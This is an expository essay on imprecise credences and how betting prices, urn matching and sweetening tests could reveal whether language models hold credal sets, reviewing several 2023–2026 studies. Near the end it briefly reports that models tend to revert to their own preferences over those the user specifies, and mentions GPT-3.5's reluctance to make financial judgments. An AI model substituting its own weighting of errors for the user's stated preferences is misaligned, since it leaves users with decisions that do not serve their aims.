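An agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 in survival should buy a bet that pays $1 on survival at 25 cents, because the expected profit is at least 5 cents under every function in its credal set. For the same reason, it should sell the bet at 65 cents. At 45 cents, buying has an expected loss of 15 cents under the function that gives survival 0.3 and an expected profit of 15 cents under the one that gives it 0.6. The credal set favours neither buying nor selling at that price, so the agent is not committed to trading.

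The selling price adds no independent information, because selling a ticket on survival amounts to buying one on closure:

| Trade | Result if the restaurant survives | Result if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the survival ticket for 60 cents | 60 − 100 = −40 cents | +60 cents |
| Buy the closure ticket for 40 cents | −40 cents | 100 − 40 = +60 cents |

An agent that will sell a bet on survival at 60 cents should also buy a bet on closure at 40 cents. This is the betting version of the rule that a claim's upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

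The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.45 is indifferent at 45 cents and would buy at 44. An agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 is undecided at both prices, though it might buy anyway. Walley thought that most credal sets describe only some of an agent's dispositions to bet, so a purchase at 45 cents wouldn't prove that its credence is precise. Consistent refusal both to buy and to sell would be more informative.

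### A prompt that rules out a gap

Yang and colleagues separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with a betting prompt that relies on de Finetti's idea. For each candidate answer, the model gives the most it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if that answer is correct. The prices "must sum to exactly $1.00 across all answers", and software repeats the request until they do.

This rule makes a gap between buying and selling prices impossible. When exactly one answer can be right, selling the bet on A amounts to buying the bets on all the other answers, so A's selling price is $1 minus the sum of the other answers' buying prices. If all the buying prices add up to $1, A's selling price equals its buying price, whatever the model believes.

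An agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 in the restaurant's survival would name 30 cents for survival and 40 cents for closure. The software would reject these prices because they add up to only 70 cents. If the agent then added 15 cents to each, its prices would be 45 and 55 cents, the same as those of an agent with an exact credence of 0.45.

The betting prices therefore can't show whether a model's credence is imprecise, though Yang and colleagues meant them to measure ambiguity and used a separate prompt for ranges to measure imprecision. They also told the model to choose prices that maximize its expected profit, which makes little sense for a maximum price, because a bet bought at the highest acceptable price has an expected profit of zero.

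### How to test a model on both sides

A fairer test would offer the model one trade at a time and let it accept or decline. The researcher could use a ticket that returns 100 points if the restaurant survives, and try every price from 5 to 95 points in steps of 5. At each price, the model could buy or sell this ticket, or buy or sell a ticket on closure. With 20 new sessions for each of these four trades at each price, one claim would take 19 × 4 × 20 = 1,520 sessions. The model's buying price is the highest price at which it buys in at least half of the sessions, and its selling price is the lowest at which it sells in at least half.

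The sessions have to be separate because a model that sees both sides of a trade can use arithmetic to make its prices consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this effect in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. From its answers on 14 related events, they calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. With one question per session, the profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the profit, and asking about all 14 events at once reduced it to roughly what rounding would cause.

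The wording must be the same in the buying and selling sessions, except for whether the model is buying or selling. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made a model's probabilities less coherent. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects.

The researcher should also offer both sides of the bet at the same price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) considers markets in which the costs of betting for and against an outcome add up to more than $1, and shows that even a bettor with an exact credence may buy neither side. For example, if a ticket on survival costs 50 cents and one on closure costs 60, a bettor with an exact credence of 0.45 in survival would buy neither.

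Researchers can also use the model's choices to accept or decline a bet to check whether it has prices at all. Anyone who will buy a bet at one price should buy it at any lower price, a rule that *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) states formally. If a model often buys at 40 points and declines at 35, the researcher can't infer a buying price from its answers.

Points have some advantages over money. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5, found ChatGPT reluctant to make financial judgments, so its prompts told the model to imagine that it was an agent who could do anything. A reluctant model might refuse both to buy and to sell, which would look like a gap between its buying and selling prices. The study also used a story about a rare coin, which brings in what people say about collectors. Points have fewer such associations, and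 the prompt can state that each point is a ticket in a raffle for one prize. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, 20 tickets are then exactly twice as good as 10, so it has no reason to avoid risk.

### Gaps without imprecision

A gap between buying and selling prices could still have several causes. The table shows the prices, in points, that five agents would set for tickets returning 100 points. Only the second agent has an imprecise credence.

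| Agent | Buys survival up to | Sells survival from | Buys closure up to | Sells closure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credence of 0.45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Credence of 0.3 to 0.6 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Exact 0.45, asks 15 points extra to sell anything | 45 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Exact 0.45, averse to risk | 33 | 57 | 43 | 67 |
| Exact 0.45, fears that the trader knows more | 35 | 55 | 45 | 65 |

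People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. The researcher can detect it by adding the two buying prices, since a buyer doesn't yet own the bet. These prices add up to 100 for the agent that asks 15 points extra, as they would for an agent with no gap between buying and selling prices, but to only 70 for the agent with an imprecise credence.

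Language models may have the opposite tendency. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, for the most it would pay for an ordinary object and the least it would accept for it. Its selling prices were systematically lower than its buying prices, and other reasoning models showed similar patterns. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness might make models favour fair prices over their own gain.

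If a model did the same with bets, no credal set could explain it. A trader could buy a ticket from the model for 40 points, sell it back for 50 and repeat the exchange indefinitely. A weaker tendency of this kind could make the model's credence look more precise than it is. If the credence implied a gap of 30 points between buying and selling prices, but the word "sell" lowered the model's selling price by 10, the researcher would measure a gap of 20.

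Other studies of the endowment effect in models also concern goods or auctions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses an eleven-point percentage scale for both prices, which is too coarse to detect a gap of a few percentage points. In the auctions studied in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), prompts that compared buying and selling prices had small effects that varied between models.

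Comparing the two buying prices does not rule out risk aversion. The risk-averse agent in the table values *x* points at 1 − e^(−*x*/100), so each additional point is worth a little less than the last. Its buying prices add up to 76 when the ticket returns 100 points. When the ticket returns only 10 points, the agent buys the survival ticket for up to about 4.4 points and sells it for about 4.6 or more. Its gap falls from 24 percent of the payoff to about 2 percent, while the gap for the agent with imprecise credence stays at 30 percent, so the test needs several stakes to tell them apart.

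Varying the stakes wouldn't reveal loss aversion. An agent with an exact credence of 0.45 that counts losses double would buy at 29 percent of the payoff and sell at 62 percent, whether the ticket returns 10 points or 1,000. The agent with Konek's double weight on bad endorsements has the same prices. The researcher can detect loss aversion by asking for prices on a draw from an urn with exactly 45 winning balls out of 100, where any gap between the buying and selling prices must come from something other than an imprecise credence. The 2024 paper *LLM economicus?* describes a related measurement, the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount that an agent considers as good as a given gamble. If a gamble pays 100 points with probability 0.45 and the agent's certainty equivalent is 45, the agent is neutral towards that risk.

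Some models may need little correction. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 chose between sure amounts and gambles almost exactly by expected value, and Tak and colleagues found little loss aversion. But prompts can change this. When the prompt induced fear, the model almost never gambled. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), instructions to seek risk raised the lowest prices models would accept as sellers in auctions, while instructions to avoid risk left those prices close to the default.

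An agent may also suspect that anyone who offers a bet knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who use this suspicion to explain some human betting without imprecise credences. Suppose the agent's credence in survival is 0.45 and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the trader already knows the restaurant's fate. A trader who knows will always offer the winning side to themselves, and one who doesn't will offer to buy or sell at random. If the trader offers to sell a survival ticket, the agent should lower its credence:

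$$\frac{0.45\times 0.4}{0.45\times 0.4+0.55\times 0.6}\approx 0.35$$

The trader would offer to sell with probability 0.4 if the restaurant were going to survive (half of 0.8) and 0.6 if it were going to close (half of 0.8, plus 0.2). If the trader offers to buy instead, the agent's credence rises to about 0.55. So the agent will buy at prices up to 35 points and sell at prices of 55 or more, although it has an exact credence at every stage.

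The urn with 45 winning balls wouldn't reveal this fear, because nobody knows in advance which ball will come out. The researcher has to let software pick the side and the price at random and tell the model so. Models do express suspicion about offers. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would make up for various inconveniences, and they often called an offer of money for no waiting time "suspicious".

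A model could also copy a gap between buying and selling prices from text about trading, where dealers buy low and sell high. To control for this, the researcher can describe the outcomes without mentioning a trade: "You gain 55 points if the restaurant survives and lose 45 if it closes. Do you accept?" This offer is equivalent both to buying a bet on survival at 45 points and to selling a bet on closure at 55. If the gap disappears under the neutral wording, it depended on the words "buy" and "sell". If it remains, the model might still have learned from text that people avoid unfamiliar gambles, so the researcher would also want to check that the gap narrows as the model receives specific evidence.

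### Prices that models have given so far

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks a language model for both a buying price and a selling price for the same bet. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) measures how much models would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, but it covers only the buying side. Other experiments use a single probability as the price for both sides.

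Andrews and Sarkar did this with fifteen models. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a standardized return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, but 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

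These profits assume that the model would trade in both directions at the number it states. Suppose a model gives survival 0.40 in one session and closure 0.45 in another. If these are fair prices, the model faces a sure loss, because a trader can buy both tickets from it for 85 cents. If they are buying prices, they are coherent and imply a range of 0.40 to 0.55 for survival. Had the model given 0.60 and 0.55, the numbers could only be coherent as selling prices. The guaranteed profit is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish caution about buying from caution about selling. *From Prompts to Posteriors* is even less informative here, because its 2026 check on complements records only whether the two probabilities fail to add up to 1, not by how much.

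Andrews and Sarkar also prove that the guaranteed profit equals the smallest margin within which one could adjust all the stated probabilities to make them coherent. A model could therefore avoid a sure loss by buying at that margin below each number and selling at the same margin above it. On average, GPT-OSS-120B would need a gap of about 0.4 percentage points between its buying and selling prices, and Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 40. So a gap of 40 points could serve only to protect a model from its own inconsistency. Random variation isn't the main reason for the inconsistency, at least in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time.

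Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested four small open models and treated the probability of an affirmative answer as the price of a claim. The same claim often had different prices in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was 0.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's prices were nearly consistent for capital cities but not for comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where the median profit was 0.43 to 0.48.

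The largest possible profit on such pairs of prices is 0.5, so the model must have been close to certain of claims about rivers that contradicted each other. Although the model knows less about rivers, these prices don't show that its credences about them are imprecise, because an agent that knows it is ignorant should offer low buying prices on both sides. Dragonevskiy found that the larger model was coherent on most items and nearly as confident as possible about them, so a model with no gap between its buying and selling prices may simply be overconfident.

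Dragonevskiy proposes training models to quote Walley's two prices, with a wide gap indicating that a model has no basis for a commitment. One set of simulated bettors would exploit logical inconsistencies, and another would punish unjustified precision to keep the gap from collapsing. Dragonevskiy lists this part of the proposal as untested. Even if the training worked, the gap might not represent an imprecise credence. Dragonevskiy conjectures that, in the simplest case, the gap would be as wide as a credible interval for an unknown chance. Such an interval can be wide even when the agent's credence is exact, as with the unknown coin.

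### Matching a bet to an urn

Researchers have made more progress with people. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, point out that an agent's bets mix its probability range with its attitude to imprecision. A common model in economics supposes that the agent values a bet by a weighted average of its lower and upper probabilities, with a weight *α* on the lower one:

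$$V(X)=\alpha\,\underline{P}(X)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{P}(X)$$

If *α* is 1, an agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 in survival will pay up to 30 cents for the $1 ticket, as Walley's interpretation requires. If *α* is 0.6, it will pay up to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 42 cents. It will pay up to 52 cents for the ticket on closure, so it should sell the survival ticket for 48 cents or more. The gap between its buying and selling prices is then 6 cents, although the width of its credence is still 0.3. In general, the gap is the width multiplied by 2*α* − 1.

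Two prices therefore can't determine the range. In an example from Abdellaoui and colleagues, a person values a bet on one colour at 0.66 and a bet on the other at 0.26. Those values fit a range of 0.5 to 0.9 with *α* = 0.6 and a range of 0.65 to 0.75 with *α* = 0.9 equally well.

The solution is to compare the bet with one on an urn whose contents are only partly known. Suppose an urn has 100 balls, with at least 30 red, at least 40 blue, and the other 30 either colour. The probability of red is then between 0.3 and 0.6. If a person is indifferent between betting that the restaurant survives and betting on red, and between betting that it closes and betting on blue, their range for survival is 0.3 to 0.6. The weight *α* applies equally to the restaurant and the urn, so it cancels out. The person's aversion to risk also cancels out, because both bets pay the same prize.

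The method fails if *α* is exactly 0.5, because the person's choices then depend only on the midpoint of the range. An urn with a range of 0.2 to 0.7 would match the restaurant just as well. A model that bet according to the midpoints of its ranges would therefore seem to have precise credences even if it had a credal set.

Participants found their matching urn by making choices and then confirming them on a slider with two handles, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue. The computer picked one of the resulting choices at random and played it for a prize of €20. Within each list of choices, a participant did best by answering honestly. In theory, they could have done better by using their answer to influence which choices went on the list, but this would have led them to report extreme intervals such as 0 to 1. Only one participant reported such intervals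 for more than half of the events.

The first experiment involved 101 people and bags of 100 green and yellow chips. Before betting, each participant learned how many green chips had come up in 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. Two other experiments used winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney (80 people) and marks in entrance exams at a French business school (52 people). Of the 233 participants, 230 had an average range wider than zero. The ranges narrowed as evidence grew. At least 90 percent of the people who saw samples of both 4 and 100 draws with the same share of green had a narrower range after 100.

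Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked people to state ranges directly. When people had seen few draws, the stated ranges were about as wide on average as those inferred from bets, but after 100 draws they were significantly wider. People who stated wide ranges for some bags tended to have wide ranges in their bets on others, but the correlation was only 0.23. Stated ranges may therefore be good enough for estimating the average opinion of a large group, but they are much weaker evidence about an individual, such as a particular language model.

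### What is an incentive for a model?

The same urns would work in a prompt, but it is less clear what would replace the €20. A model told "you will receive 20 points" gets nothing it can spend, and it usually won't remember winning in the next session. Its choice might show what it would do for points, or only what it predicts a person would do for money.

Asking the model whether it cares about the reward doesn't settle the matter. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about various gains and losses. The ratings were systematic but not fully tied to the models' choices. A choice model built from GPT-5 nano's own ratings predicted its decisions no better than one fitted to pooled data.

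A functionalist could answer that points are an incentive if they play the right role in the model's choices. A researcher can check this before testing any beliefs. The model should prefer 60 points to 50, prefer a 50 percent chance of 100 points to a 40 percent chance, and still choose the better of two tickets when the prompt describes them in a new way. If it fails these checks, its prices are weak evidence of its credences. If it passes, its prices at least respond to the points the bet offers, though it could still be imitating a person who wants points.

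Developers can also use the points as the reward in training, but this would probably remove the gap that the researcher wants to measure. Training on the Brier score would similarly favour single numbers. Suppose that, for each of the same 1,000 restaurants, of which 450 survive, software offers to buy or sell a $1 ticket at a random price between 0 and 100 cents. If the model buys below 45 cents and sells above it, its average profit is about 25 cents per restaurant. If it declines to trade between 30 and 60 cents, it earns about 2 cents less per restaurant, so training would push it to trade at every price.

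### Refusing a guaranteed gain

Adam Elga's objection to imprecise credences concerns the same lost profit. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone offers it bet A and then immediately offers it bet B. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing about the weather between them.

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.7 |
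|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| B | +15 | −10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |

Each bet has a negative expected value under some function in the agent's credal set, so the agent may refuse each one. If it refuses both, it gives up a certain gain of 5. An agent with an exact credence *p* in rain would never refuse both, because the expected value of A, 15 − 25*p*, is negative only if *p* is above 0.6, and the expected value of B, 25*p* − 10, is negative only if *p* is below 0.4.

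Each bet amounts to paying 10 for a ticket that returns 25, so the price is 40 percent of the payoff. The agent's buying prices for rain and for dry weather are both 30 percent, so it can turn down both tickets at 40 percent, although one of them is bound to win. Elga concludes that a rational agent's credences should be precise, because he thinks that no satisfactory rule for acting on imprecise credences forbids refusing both bets.

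Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that the agent should choose a plan for the whole sequence. Accepting both bets beats refusing both by 5 under every function in the credal set, so refusing both is a bad plan. The agent may still refuse A, but should then accept B. However, A is no longer available when the agent decides on B. If the agent could reasonably have refused B when nobody had offered A, it is hard to see why having turned down A should matter. A defender might answer that people often have reason to stick to a plan even when a single step looks optional. Someone who does not accept this kind of reason will side with Elga.

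Another reply is that missing a gain is less serious than suffering a loss. An agent that refuses both bets ends up where it started, while an agent with incoherent prices can end up poorer whatever happens. This is true, but it doesn't explain why an agent that wants money should pass up a sure gain of 5 when it knows in advance that both bets will be offered.

The agent could also choose one function from its set whenever it has to act. If it uses 0.5, each bet has an expected value of 2.5 and it accepts both. This avoids the problem, but the agent then bets as if it had a precise credence, so a researcher who saw only its bets would have no reason to attribute a range to it.

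Elga's bets can be useful for testing a model even if all of these replies fail, because an irrational agent can still have an imprecise credence. The researcher would announce both offers at the start of one conversation and then make them in turn. Offering them in separate sessions would be a weaker test, because the model could not collect the 5 within any one session. Even in a single conversation, a model might refuse both bets for reasons other than imprecise credence. An agent with an exact credence of 0.5 that counts losses double and considers each bet on its own would value each at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and refuse both. The researcher should therefore offer the same pair on a coin that the prompt describes as fair. If the model accepts both bets on the coin but refuses both on the weather, loss aversion alone can't explain the difference.

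## Whether a model's choices fit a range or a single number

A researcher can also study a model's credence without prices, by offering it a choice between a bet and a lottery ticket. Suppose both pay 100 points, the bet if the restaurant survives and the ticket with a known chance of 45 percent. An agent with an exact credence above 0.45 should choose the bet, and one with a lower credence should choose the ticket. An agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 has no settled preference, because the bet's expected value ranges from 30 to 60 points across its credal set, while the ticket's is 45.

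### The sweetening test

Philosophers distinguish such an undecided agent from an indifferent one by slightly improving one option, which they call sweetening. An indifferent agent's credence is exactly 45 percent, so if the ticket's chance rises to 46 percent, it should choose the ticket. The undecided agent still has no preference, because 46 percent is also within its range of 30 to 60 percent.

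A model that has to choose will pick something even if it has no preference, so researchers can test for a missing preference by offering swaps. In one session, the prompt tells the model that it holds the restaurant bet and can exchange it for a 46 percent ticket. In another, the model holds a 45 percent ticket and can exchange it for the restaurant bet. An agent with an exact credence keeps the bet in the first session only if its credence is at least 0.46, and keeps the ticket in the second only if its credence is at most 0.45. No exact credence meets both conditions, but an undecided agent can keep what it holds in both sessions because it has no reason to swap.

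A model might also refuse both swaps because it tends to keep whatever bet it already has. To check for this, the researcher can replace the restaurant with an urn that has exactly 45 winning balls out of 100. If the model won't trade a bet on that urn for a 46 percent ticket, its refusals in the restaurant case aren't evidence that its credence about the restaurant is a range.

Another way is to offer tickets with different chances in many separate sessions and count how often the model chooses the ticket. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which four agents would do so:

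| Agent | 25% ticket | 35% ticket | 45% ticket | 55% ticket | 65% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credence of 0.45, with random errors | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |
| A new exact credence in each session, spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 17 | 50 | 83 | 100 |
| Credence of 0.3 to 0.6, picks at random when undecided | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Credence of 0.3 to 0.6, goes by its lower probability | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

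Only the agent that picks at random when undecided has a flat stretch with steep edges. The cautious agent in the last row makes the same choices as an agent with an exact credence of 0.3, so the researcher would also have to offer a bet on closure to tell them apart. The agent with the exact credence values that bet at 70 points, and the cautious agent values it at 40.

The first row uses a standard formula in which the probability of choosing the ticket is 1/(1 + e^(−20*d*)), where *d* is the ticket's chance of winning minus the agent's credence. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies formulas of this kind, with a sensitivity parameter in place of the 20. When the parameter is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as it grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner points out that the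 method applies only to theories that rank options by a single value. Levi's theory doesn't do this, because it allows two options to be acceptable without being equally good. A researcher who fitted the formula to the third row would conclude that the agent had one credence and made many errors, and would miss that it never erred outside the range.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a sweetening test on a language model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that check whether one number can predict many choices.

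### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which some players secretly work against the others, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment and judges whether the average outcome will be higher under condition A than condition B.

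The researchers used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, once as a number from 0 to 1, once as one of five probability bands, and once on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In another, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, they asked for decisions on stated terms, in three forms that are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected value. For example, in one prompt they offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth accepting if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent. In a second, they told the model to screen the patient if the probability was at least 20 percent. In a third, they told it that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The remaining nine prompts used the same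 three forms with thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. The stated probability varies randomly around *z*. The probability of a "yes" to decision *j* rises with *z* according to this formula:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}=a_j+b_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad b_j>0$$

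The constants *a* and *b* can differ between prompts but not between cases. The researchers estimated them from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

Smolin and Wilder measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general capability. They also predicted decisions in a form or domain that they had left out when estimating the constants. These predictions remained accurate for the best models but got noticeably worse for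 weaker ones.

A single stated probability was nearly as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90 percent of their combined improvement over guessing. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

### Evidence against a range, and its limits

If the models had credal sets and acted cautiously on them, their thresholds should have differed across the three forms of the same decision. Suppose an agent's ranges are all 0.2 wide, it states the midpoint, and it always picks the option whose worst case is least bad. It accepts the 4-to-1 bet only if its lower probability is at least 0.2, so its midpoint must be at least 0.30. But if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as needless screening, the worst case for not screening depends on the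 upper probability, and the agent screens at midpoints of 0.14 and above. An agent with an exact credence has a threshold of 0.20 in both cases.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability thresholds that models used. Weaker models often used a higher threshold when the decision took the form of a bet, as a cautious agent with a range would, though risk aversion would have the same effect. In the strongest models, the differences between forms of the decision largely disappeared, which is good evidence that these models don't combine wide ranges with caution.

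The researchers also tested whether a second hidden number would help predict the models' answers. Suppose a model states 0.30 for two patients, with a range of 0.28 to 0.32 for one and 0.10 to 0.50 for the other. A cautious agent would accept the 4-to-1 bet on the first patient and decline it on the second. Predicting both choices would require a second number that records the width of the range. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, two hidden numbers predicted the answers about as well as one.

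A second hidden number is not the same as a width, however. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, it makes a "yes" more or less likely, but it can't make a model's choices more random in one case than in another, as an undecided agent that picks at random would require. The second number would also be useless if the width depended on the midpoint, as it would for a model whose ranges were always narrow near 0 and 1 and wide near 0.5. It would be useless too if all the ranges had about the same width, which is possible because the cases within each domain came with similar kinds of information. A stronger test would pair cases that have the same midpoint but very different evidence, like the two coins.

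The prompts also required a yes or no answer. An agent with a range of 0.10 to 0.50 has no correct answer when the prompt says to screen the patient if the probability is at least 20 percent, because some functions in its set put the probability above 20 percent and others below. If the agent used the midpoint of its range to answer such questions, all 16 answers would fit a single number.

All the bets paid out if the event happened, and none paid out if it didn't. An agent with a range of 0.15 to 0.45 that stated 0.15 and bet accordingly would look like an agent with an exact credence of 0.15. A bet against the event, such as a bet that the patient is healthy, would distinguish the two agents. The prompts about the consequences of errors partly fill this gap, because doing nothing has bad consequences in them, but only if the model weighs those consequences by the worst case.

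The results favour a single number, but the model could still have a credal set and act on its midpoint. A defender of imprecise credences could say that people with rough opinions make everyday decisions this way. An interpretationist would reply that the set adds nothing if one number predicts everything the model does. That reply is reasonable for these 16 prompts, but none of them gave the model a chance to show indecision.

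### Where the number comes from

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's stated probability varies from run to run. They had two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case they sampled five chains of reasoning, and from each chain they sampled five probability answers. About half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the chains. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences in reasoning alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would the randomness that remained after the reasoning was fixed.

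The share suggests that a model partly settles on its answer as it writes, like the agent in the second row of the table above. It comes from repeated answers to one case, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's answers about different patients are arbitrary. A model's answers were usually easier to predict from other answers that followed the same piece of reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. The difference was sometimes large, so a researcher who compares a model's statements with its choices should collect both after the same reasoning.

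*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a related pattern. When researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers often broke the rules of probability, for instance by giving different numbers to equivalent claims. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. A model that works out a new exact credence for each conversation would behave this way, but so would one with a credal set that picks one function at the start of each conversation and sticks to it. Having the model reason for longer might separate the two explanations. If the variation between conversations comes from hurried estimates, it should shrink with more reasoning, but variation from arbitrary picks should remain.

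### When statements and actions disagree

If a model's choices contradict the probability it states, that probability may be a poor summary of an imprecise credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests for such contradictions that don't require knowing the model's preferences. The tests apply to any agent that roughly maximizes expected utility, even if it makes random errors.

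The first test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease and diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the model has no other relevant information, those 20 should be ill no more often than the other 80. If they are ill more often, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out. The second test checks whether the model's actions shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises.

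Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each case the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information that the stated probabilities lacked. To measure how much, the researchers trained a program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and then with the decision added. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by about 15 percent for Llama-4 Scout. The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the combinations.

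The models did better on the second test. Their actions moved reliably in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever. The other six were inconclusive.

Noise in the stated number is enough to explain a failure of the first test. Suppose a model has an exact credence about each patient but states it with random errors of up to 10 points. Among the patients for whom it states 30 percent, its credence is 25 percent for some and 35 percent for others. The model diagnoses the second group more often, and if its credences are informative, that group is also ill more often. Its decisions therefore add information to the stated number even though every credence is exact. Using separate sessions adds noise because the model reasons afresh before each answer. A researcher could reduce the noise by averaging many stated probabilities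 for each patient before repeating the test.

An imprecise credence doesn't predict the same failure. If a model stated the midpoint of its range and decided by the lower end, its decisions would reveal the width of the range. But the width would add information about the diagnosis only if patients with the same midpoint but different widths were ill at different rates. Passing the test wouldn't show that a credence is precise either. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acted and stated probabilities at random would also pass.

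A model may also have a clear credence but different aims from the user. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that research on confidence rarely tests whether models use it to choose actions when the payoffs change. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), another study led by Yamin found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones the user specifies. If a user says that a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, but the model acts as if it were nine times as bad, the model will diagnose the illness at a stated probability of 15 percent, when the user's preferences require at least 33 percent. The mismatch comes from how the model weighs the two errors, not from its credence.

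Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger contradictions. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

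Noise or indecision can't explain betting on the wrong side most of the time, because an agent that picked sides at random would be right about half the time. The models were also consistent. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing expected money to maximizing the expected logarithm of money, which rewards caution, the directions of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9.

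A model could produce this pattern by mistakenly betting on whatever it expects to happen, regardless of the goal. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 percent chance and the market gives it 90 percent. The profitable bet is against the event, since a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 10 cents and is worth 30 cents by the model's estimate. A model making this mistake would bet on the event instead. Pal and colleagues first checked that models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at market probabilities of 25 and 75 percent, and nearly all chose the right side. But that test can't detect this mistake, because neither side of the coin is more likely.

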